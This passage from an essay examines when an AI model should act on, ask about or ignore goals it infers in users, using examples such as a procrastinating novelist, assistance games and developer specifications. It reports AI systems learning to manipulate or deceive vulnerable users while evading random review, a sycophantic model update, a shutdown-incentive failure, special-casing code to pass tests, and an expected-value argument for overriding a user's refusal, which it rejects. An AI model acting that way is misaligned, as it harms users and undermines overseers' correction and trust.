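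The phone experiment also suggests that most refusals have mundane causes. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits. The researchers then walked people through the process, and 89% of those offered limits set ones that would have reduced their use. Most phones already have a similar feature, but Allcott and colleagues say people rarely use it, partly because it is buried in the settings menu. An assistant could easily fix that. If the novelist still refused after the assistant offered to set everything up, fear would be a more likely explanation, but so would a wish to keep her evenings as they are.

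People readily accept a tool that requires nothing of them. Giné and colleagues offered another group of smokers wallet-sized cards with pictures such as a blackened lung. More than 99% took one, but the cards had no significant effect on quitting. A year later, only about one in twenty still used them to resist cravings.

### What helped barriers work

Payments alone roughly doubled the share of employees who used the gym in a given week, but the effect had almost disappeared two months after the money stopped. The group that was also offered contracts kept about half of its gain during those two months. *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, the journal version of the study by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, reports a difference detectable several years later. At least 70% of the extra exercise during the payment period was new, rather than moved from another gym.

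The contract followed four weeks of paying people to start going to the gym, and it required only one visit a fortnight. They had to continue something they had already started, whereas people with the smoking account had to quit completely. Royer and colleagues suggest that a month may be too short to form a habit, and that the contract kept some people going long enough to form one. Others may have borrowed the idea and made their own promises.

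Some of the benefit of a commitment device may come from simply being offered it. In the largest wave of the smoking experiment, 18% of those who signed up passed the test at 12 months, compared with 11% of those who refused and 8.5% of the control group. (These figures count everyone who didn't take the test as a smoker.) Too few people signed up for the deposits to explain the whole gain of the group offered the account over the control group. The rest could be chance, but Giné and colleagues suggest that knowing about the account may have made quitting seem more desirable or achievable.

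The phone limits worked partly because people chose them in advance and couldn't change them until the next day. The pull of the apps was also often weak. People in the paid group gave up nearly an hour a day for $2.50 an hour, so they can't have valued much of that time highly. Participants seem to have been glad of the limits. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep them for another three weeks, and they reported fewer signs of addiction, though their overall well-being did not clearly improve.

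Barriers have worked best when people knew about the urge, wanted help against it and had something else to do. The novelist might meet the first two conditions once she accepted the assistant's explanation. But she wouldn't meet the third if her only alternative to the videos was the manuscript she feared.

### Satisfying the goal instead

If the assistant can't block a goal, it might look for an easier way to meet it, which sometimes works. In the discussion of *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder described how he handled the urge to keep checking a locked door. He crossed his fingers in an odd pattern as he locked it and kept them crossed until he could write down the time. Looking at the note later mostly removed the urge. An assistant connected to the lock could keep that record for him.

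It could also make things worse. Another person in the discussion proposed a camera above the stove so that people could check it from their phones. A third cited research suggesting that repeated checking makes people trust their memories less. A note that settles the matter once is useful, but someone with a live picture might look at it fifty times a day.

Some aims can be met only through the person's own effort. One commenter described procrastination as wanting something to have been done without wanting to experience doing it. An assistant can help with that if the task is a tax return. It could also write a novel overnight, which would satisfy a woman who only wanted the book to exist. But if she wanted to find out whether she could write one, she would learn nothing from the finished file. An assistant could still help her by finding a teacher or suggesting an easier first chapter.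 The same limit applies to the achievement motive, which psychologists look for in the stories people tell about pictures, because nobody can take pleasure in mastering a task that a machine did for them.

### When everyone's assistant seeks status

Suppose the novelist belongs to a writing group with four other people, and all five secretly want to be its most admired member. We can give each person a score for how much attention the group gives their work. An assistant can add 15 points to its user's score by arranging readings, polishing posts and prompting the user to reply to the right people. This takes the user an hour a week.

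| | No assistants | Only the novelist has one | Everyone has one | The novelist gives hers up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Priya** | 50 (1st) | 50 (1st) | 65 (1st) | 65 (1st) |
| **Tom** | 40 (2nd) | 40 (3rd) | 55 (2nd) | 55 (2nd) |
| **The novelist** | 30 (3rd) | 45 (2nd) | 45 (3rd) | 30 (4th) |
| **Cara** | 20 (4th) | 20 (4th) | 35 (4th) | 35 (3rd) |
| **Dev** | 10 (5th) | 10 (5th) | 25 (5th) | 25 (5th) |

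The first assistant moves the novelist up a place, but only by moving Tom down. Once all five people have an assistant, everyone is back in their original place, and the group spends five hours a week staying there. The novelist can't just stop, because Cara would then overtake her. Each assistant serves its user well, given what the others are doing, yet together they leave everyone worse off. Giving everyone a better assistant wouldn't help.

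The example exaggerates, because admiration isn't only a matter of rank. Five writers can respect one another more without anyone losing. People also belong to several groups, so Dev might come last among the writers and first in his running club, and an assistant could help him find a group that values what he is good at. But if he wants to be above other people, someone else has to be below him, and the assistants can't change that because the five ranks always add up to 15.

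Social media has a related trap. Allcott and colleagues cite research in which users seemed to benefit from a platform considered in isolation, but the result turned negative once the researchers counted its effects on non-users. Some users would prefer the platform not to exist, but they stay because they would miss out if they left on their own.

People can sometimes escape such traps by acting together. More than 145,000 American families have joined Wait Until 8th, a campaign in which parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. A pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. An assistant working for one parent could suggest the pledge, but it couldn't make nine other families sign. The members of the writing group could also agree to limit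 their self-promotion, but they would have to admit what they had been competing for.

### Motives that fail when acknowledged

Such an admission might defeat the purpose. Alexander quotes a commenter who says that believing what you want to signal "makes the signals more effective", even if the belief is false. The same idea is at the core of Trivers's theory of self-deception, and it implies that an assistant could frustrate some motives by openly serving them.

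A man might visit his sick aunt every week out of kindness and also, without realizing it, because his family admires him for it. A helpful assistant might suggest moving the visits to Sunday, when more relatives would see him there. If he accepts, he can no longer think of the visits as simply kind, and his relatives may sense the difference. If the suggestion disgusts him, he may stop enjoying the visits.

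Excuses are fragile in the same way. If the novelist says she has no time to write, the excuse protects her from judgment only while she half believes it. If an assistant filled her calendar and told her it was doing so to give her a reason not to write, she could no longer believe the excuse.

Part of this argument has some support. In the experiment where people could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on a test, the more confident ones were more persuasive. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone learns about a hidden motive, and the effect probably varies. A wish for two quiet hours would remain after someone mentioned it, and the novelist might enjoy them more if she stopped feeling guilty. Mentioning a wish for admiration is more likely to spoil it, but plenty of people cheerfully admit to wanting admiration.

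An assistant could avoid the problem by serving the motive secretly, booking the Sunday visit and saying that the traffic was lighter. But then it would be lying to its user, and if it had misread him, he could not correct it.

### Serving only the goals people avow

An assistant designed to pursue only the goals people state could decline to pursue a motive it had inferred, but it could not keep that motive out of its work, because people's hidden goals also affect what they openly ask for.

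Suppose the novelist asks for help with research on the harbour where her story is set. This serves her stated goal, so the assistant produces an excellent report. The next week she asks about the tides, then about the price of rope in 1840, and then for a fourth version of the outline. Each request is about the novel, but each takes up another evening in which she writes no page that anyone could judge. With the video app locked, she now uses the assistant to avoid that judgment. A rule that the assistant may serve only avowed goals would allow all these requests.

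The designer therefore still has to understand what a behaviour does for someone, even when a barrier can block it. Without that understanding, nobody can tell whether the novelist's lock has freed two hours for her book, taken away her only rest, or just led her to do something else. The assistant would at least have to look beyond the locked app and check whether she was writing more and was glad of the change.

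Barriers are still worth offering. Many people want them, and users were willing to pay for a phone limit even though they could get around it. The experiments support barriers that the person chooses and can relax after a delay, combined with help doing whatever she wants to do instead. They give little support to an assistant that decides which of her motives are legitimate and locks out the others. She would have good reason to remove such a lock, even when the assistant was right about her motives.

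## When should an AI act on, ask about or ignore a goal it has inferred?

An assistant can act on a goal it has inferred, ask the person about it, or ignore it. The choice depends partly on how sure the assistant is that the person has the goal. But acting on the goal can be a mistake even when she probably has it, and if she plainly says she doesn't, it may still be more likely than not that she does.

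### Assistance games

The standard mathematical treatment is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot act in the same surroundings and both receive the reward

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are what the person and the robot do, and *θ* stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and revises these as it watches her.

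Because the robot and the person share one reward, the robot has reason to learn what she wants and she has reason to teach it, so no one has to program either aim separately. She may even benefit from exaggerating. For example, the novelist might spend a whole Sunday at her desk in the week she gets a new assistant, to make sure it understands what she wants.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same group, considers a robot that can act, shut itself down, or first let the person decide. If she knows what she wants and answers accordingly, letting her decide is never worse on average, apart from the time it takes:

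average of max(*U*, 0) ≥ max(average of *U*, 0)

Here *U* is how much the robot's action is worth to her. The left side is the case where she allows the action only when it is good for her, and the right side is the case where the robot has to decide based on the average value of *U*.

These results depend on the person knowing *θ*, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot does not. That assumption holds for Tim, who knows which Jon he wants to call, but it fails when a person hasn't noticed their own goal, because then neither player knows *θ*. Concealed goals also fit the game awkwardly, because it has only two players and people often hide such goals from a third party, such as an employer who reads the logs.

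### The price of a question

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that the novelist wants two hours each evening in which nobody needs her. It could silence her calls and messages from nine to eleven. This is worth 10 to her if the assistant is right. If it is wrong, she misses calls she wanted, which costs her 30. A question costs 1, for the interruption. If the assistant simply acts, the expected value is

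(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 30) = −2

If it asks, and she answers truthfully, it silences the phone only when she wants that:

(0.7 × 10) − 1 = 6

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant should ask. With these numbers, asking is better than doing nothing once the assistant is more than 10% sure, and acting without asking is best only above about 97%.

If the assistant took a smaller step, so that calls from her family still came through and she could turn the sound back on with one tap, the harm from a mistake might be 3 instead of 30. Acting would then be worth 6.1, slightly more than asking. A good assistant can therefore do many small, reversible things without asking.

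People do not always answer truthfully, though. Suppose half of those who want the time alone would deny it, because it sounds selfish. Asking is then worth

(0.35 × 10) − 1 = 2.5

If she says no, the chance that she wants the time falls only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%. The assistant would still think she probably wants it, but it should leave her phone alone, because acting on that belief would leave her about 8 points worse off on average.

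Some people also agree with whatever an assistant suggests, as participants in the feed interviews did. The last row of the table assumes that one in five of those who don't want the time would say yes anyway:

| How people answer | Value of asking | Chance she has the goal after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone is truthful** | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| **Half of those with the goal deny it** | 2.5 | 100% | 54% |
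| **The same, and a fifth of the others agree** | 0.7 | 85% | 59% |

In that case, asking is barely worth the interruption. The assistant would do better to improve the question, for example by first asking how she would like her evenings to go and only then mentioning its guess.

### When the numbers favour overriding a refusal

The same calculation can also work against the user's wishes. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure. Silencing the phone without asking is then worth 6, while asking and respecting the answer is worth 3.5, because half of the people who would have been glad of the quiet say no. After a refusal, the assistant is still 82% sure, and silencing the phone is still worth 2.7. An assistant that only maximised expected value would therefore override her refusal, or never ask her at all.

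A known weakness of assistance games is that the robot defers because it is uncertain about what humans want, so it has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which an error in the robot's model of what humans want removes its incentive to obey an order to shut down.

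The sums also leave out that silencing someone's phone is worse when she has just told the assistant not to. If that adds 20 to the harm whenever she meant what she said, the expected value of overriding her is about −1, and the assistant should do as she asked. The 90% figure also needs justifying, and there is little evidence that language models can infer motives that accurately.

A designer could require the assistant to accept a refusal, however confident it is that the user secretly wants what they refused. Some users would then miss out on things they wanted but wouldn't admit to wanting. But every user would know that the assistant will accept a "no", and would have less reason to hide things from it. That seems a good trade, given how uncertain inferences about hidden motives are.

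### Secret wants that no denial can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour. In his example, a psychoanalyst could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it suffers from repression, and that a man who gives his life to save the child has achieved sublimation. An assistant could reason just as loosely about the novelist by treating both her agreement and her denial as evidence that she fears being judged.

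If every possible answer would make the assistant more confident, probability theory shows that its reasoning contains a mistake. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that a person has the fear, and expects an irritable answer from 60% of people who have it and 30% of people who don't. An irritable answer then raises its confidence to 82%, and a calm one lowers it to 57%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the two figures must average to the original 70%, so if one answer raises the assistant's confidence, the other has to lower it. A designer could catch the mistake by having the assistant record, before it asks, which answers would lower its estimate.

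An assistant can do harm by accusing someone of a hidden motive, even if it never acts on the inference. If an assistant that has read all of a woman's messages tells her that she secretly resents her mother, she cannot prove that she doesn't.

### What a question gives away

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a paper on robots that learn by asking, points out that a robot's questions also show people what it has learned. For example, a robot learning to stack dishes shows someone several ways of doing it and asks which is best. If it stacks the dishes in every option but carries them at different heights, the person may gather that it is sure it should stack them but unsure how high to carry them.

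This openness is welcome when the question is about dishes. But if an assistant asks a man whether he wants it to hide photographs of his former partner, he and anyone reading over his shoulder learn that it has noticed him looking at them.

An inference can expose people even if nobody asks them anything. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted personal traits from what people had liked on Facebook. Their model could distinguish a gay man from a straight man in 88% of pairs, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had connected with explicitly gay groups. An AI can store such an inference in a memory file that an employer or a court could obtain, whereas a friend's hunch leaves no such file. European law partly recognises the problem. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation gets the same special protection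 as a direct statement of it.

The simplest safeguard is for an assistant not to infer goals it doesn't need to know. If Tim calls someone named Jon late at night, the assistant needs to know which Jon he calls, but it doesn't need to work out why.

### Deciding on someone else's behalf

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill argued that a passer-by may seize the man, because the man does not want to fall into the river. The passer-by acts on a goal the man has not stated, and few people would object. But Mill added that if the danger is uncertain, others should only warn the man, since he alone can judge whether the risk is worth taking.

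Almost everyone shares the goal of not drowning, there is no time to ask the man, and he can still cross somewhere else. The novelist's case differs in all three respects. Kulveit and Hadshar's imaginary case, in which an assistant books a user a horrible holiday, is also different, because the assistant had plenty of time to ask.

People also disagree about how much protection they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of them mentioned, and 49% asked for it. Some people wanted guardrails and others rejected them. People often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do when a user asks.

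The answers averaged 40 words and mostly reflect what came to mind first, but the distinction between defaults and requests still seems useful. An assistant could say little about its users' motives by default, and users who want more comment could ask for it.

### Training on users' approval

An assistant that wrongly infers that a user has a goal may lead the user to adopt it, and then find plenty of evidence for the inference. Training on users' approval can reward this.

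In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, for example in therapy-like conversations. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. One told a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his week. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so a developer who sampled conversations at random could easily miss the problem. Further safety training and automatic filters helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

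The researchers built the vulnerability into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. But a milder failure has occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

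Flattery can also change what people want to do next. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

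In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for related patterns in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. So if the novelist gives an assistant a thumbs-up for telling her that she needs rest more than a book, her approval is weak evidence that the assistant is right.

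### Judging an assistant that changes what people want

If an assistant changes someone's preferences, it is unclear whether to judge the assistant by the old preferences or the new ones. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proposed a model in which the person's reward function is part of the situation that the AI's actions can alter. Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that when preferences can change, existing methods favour those from different moments. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences that people show in demonstrations, training on human ratings favours their later verdicts, and recommender systems favour whatever engages people immediately.

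Suppose the novelist's assistant could talk her out of the book or book her a writing course:

| | Value by what she wants now | Value by what she would want if she gave up writing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave her alone** | 0 | 0 |
| **Talk her out of the book** | −5 | +8 |
| **Book a writing course** | +6 | −1 |

The best action depends on which column is used, and the mathematics doesn't settle that choice. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious criterion, under which an action is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences. In this example, only doing nothing meets the criterion. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would often lead to inaction in real cases too.

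They accept that AI systems will influence people, and they try to limit that influence. In their proposal, a system may try to improve a person's well-being only if it keeps conflict between her immediate wants and deeper values low, does not change her preferences too much, does not worsen her factual errors, and produces a result she endorses afterwards. When it is unsure what she wants, it should also keep her options open.

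These conditions are hard to write down well. For the limit on influence, Kanwal and Tran compare what a person would want at each time with the system and without it. If Δ(*t*) is the gap at time *t*, they require

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*

where *B* and *δ* are limits that somebody has to choose. Suppose one good question leads the novelist to value time alone by 1 point more, for good. The gap is then 1 in every later week, so it uses up 52 points of the budget in a year, although the assistant influenced her only once. A craze worth 10 points that faded after a fortnight would use up 20. The formula therefore penalises lasting insights more than passing manias.

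An assistant could easily meet other conditions in the wrong way. If it talked the novelist out of all interest in writing, she would have no inner conflict left and might sincerely endorse the result. The limit on influence would have to rule this out. But Kanwal and Tran concede that no intervention is a poor baseline for comparison when someone's preferences already harm them, as in addiction.

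The paper is a sketch without experiments, and it doesn't specify how to make most of the measurements. Its advice to keep options open is the easiest part to use now, because an assistant can often follow it without measuring anyone's preferences. For example, the assistant can silence the phone for one evening and say that it has done so, without making a permanent rule.

### The cost of taking people literally

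An assistant that does exactly what people say can also go wrong. Askell and Carlsmith give an example in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. A programmer asks an AI to edit some code so that the tests don't fail. The AI could make the code recognise the tests and treat them specially, so that they pass even though the program is still broken.

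A strictly literal assistant would also fail Harsanyi's patient, who asks for the wrong medicine by mistake. Such an assistant works best for people who can foresee what they will need and put it into words. People who are new to a subject, frightened or ashamed usually can't, and they may need help most.

Ignoring what a person may be leaving out can be dangerous. Suppose a man who has written about feeling hopeless asks how many of his tablets would be too many. An assistant may think there is only a 10% chance that he means to harm himself. But if ignoring a real intention does 100 units of harm, answering and moving on does 10 units on average. Suppose half of the people who mean to harm themselves would admit it if asked, and that the assistant could then help them avoid that harm. Asking would prevent 5 units of harm on average and cause only 1.

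A denial would lower the chance only to about 5%, so the assistant would still have reason to withhold the number and mention where he can get help. It can do both without telling him what he secretly wants.

### What developers tell their models

Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider what the user wants right now, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", along with the goals behind the request and any standards the user takes for granted. Claude should also respect users' right to decide about their own lives and give weight to their long-term well-being. It should not make "too many of its own assumptions about what the user “really” wants", and should ask if a request is truly ambiguous. But Askell and Carlsmith also list needless clarifying questions among the things that make an assistant annoying.

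If the novelist asks about the price of rope in 1840, the AI should probably give her a good answer and perhaps mention that her outline is now on its fourth version. The guidance is less clear if she comes to depend on such research instead of writing. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection", which raises all the difficulties of the endorsement test again. They also let Claude respond differently if it can reasonably infer that someone's dependence isn't in her interest, so Claude's inference can change the help the novelist gets before she has said anything about her dependence. Their rule that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive limits how it can do this, though Claude may keep its opinions to itself.

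OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can handle situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people need it most, but that "a model that privately decides what someone “really” wants" undermines people's agency.

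The passage gives the example of an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model may mention the possible regret and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This rule addresses refusals more clearly than anything in Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness. If the novelist says no, the model can't act on a forecast that she would say yes after a month of reflection.

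The difference partly reflects how the two companies write. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the gap may have widened. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, OpenAI argues for a chain of command by saying that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

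Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about hard cases. The angry email seems to be one of these, since waiting until morning does little harm and most people have regretted sending such an email. It is much harder to say what a model should raise, and how often, with someone who has talked about a novel for years and written only four pages.

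According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also added guidance on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's preferences. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use this context silently or naturally where possible, and should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request or reveal private information. Using context silently is fine for a known taste, such as a preference for short answers, but it is a bad default for a suspected motive, because the user can't correct a guess she never sees.

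Both companies are describing what they want from their models, which may behave differently. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this about Claude.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

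A company can break this rule without meaning to harm anyone. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend it to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance because human feedback rewarded those techniques. The rule could therefore cover behaviour like that of the models trained on simulated users.

The requirement of significant harm still excludes many cases. An assistant that secretly arranged a holiday to break up a couple might well violate the ban. A video app that kept the novelist watching for another half-hour probably would not, and neither would an assistant that inferred a hidden motive and asked her about it. Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it does not list loneliness or fear of failure.

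### Responses to the four kinds of unavowed goal

Within these limits, the best response depends on why the person has not avowed the goal:

| Kind of goal | When to act | When to ask | When to leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unarticulated** | Usually, if a mistake is cheap and easy to undo | If the possible meanings differ in ways that matter | If acting on it would go well beyond the task |
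| **Unnoticed** | Rarely, and then openly and for a trial period | If the pattern matters to something the person has asked for | After a refusal, unless new evidence appears |
| **Concealed** | If the help would not expose the person | Privately, and only if the task or someone's safety requires it | In most other cases |
| **Disowned** | If the person has asked for help against it | When the urge is weak | If the person understands the offer and declines it |

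The case for acting is clearest when a goal is unarticulated. People rarely deny having such goals, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much harm a mistake would do. If Tim tells his phone to call Jon at 11 p.m., it should check which Jon he means, because one is his boss and a call can't be taken back. But it can guess which font he prefers.

When a person may not have noticed a goal, as with the novelist's possible fear of being judged, the assistant should describe the pattern and let her explain it. If it has to suggest reasons, it should offer several, including a dull one such as tiredness, so that she can agree without accepting the most dramatic one. One such conversation is usually enough. Raising the subject every week would wear her down, and her eventual agreement would be poor evidence that the suggested reason was right.

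If an assistant suspects that someone is concealing a search for a new job, it has no reason to say so. It can still help by telling all users of a work account that their employer can read it, so the few who need the warning get it without giving themselves away. The main exception to keeping quiet about a suspected goal is when the person or someone else is in danger, as with the man and his tablets.

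For a disowned goal, the timing of the question matters most. With the man who looks at his former partner's photographs every night, the assistant should wait until the afternoon to offer to hide them. He should also decide then what it does if he asks for them at midnight. He might choose to have it wait 20 minutes. If he still wants the photographs after that, the assistant should show them to him, because they are his, and ask him the next afternoon whether he wants to keep the arrangement.
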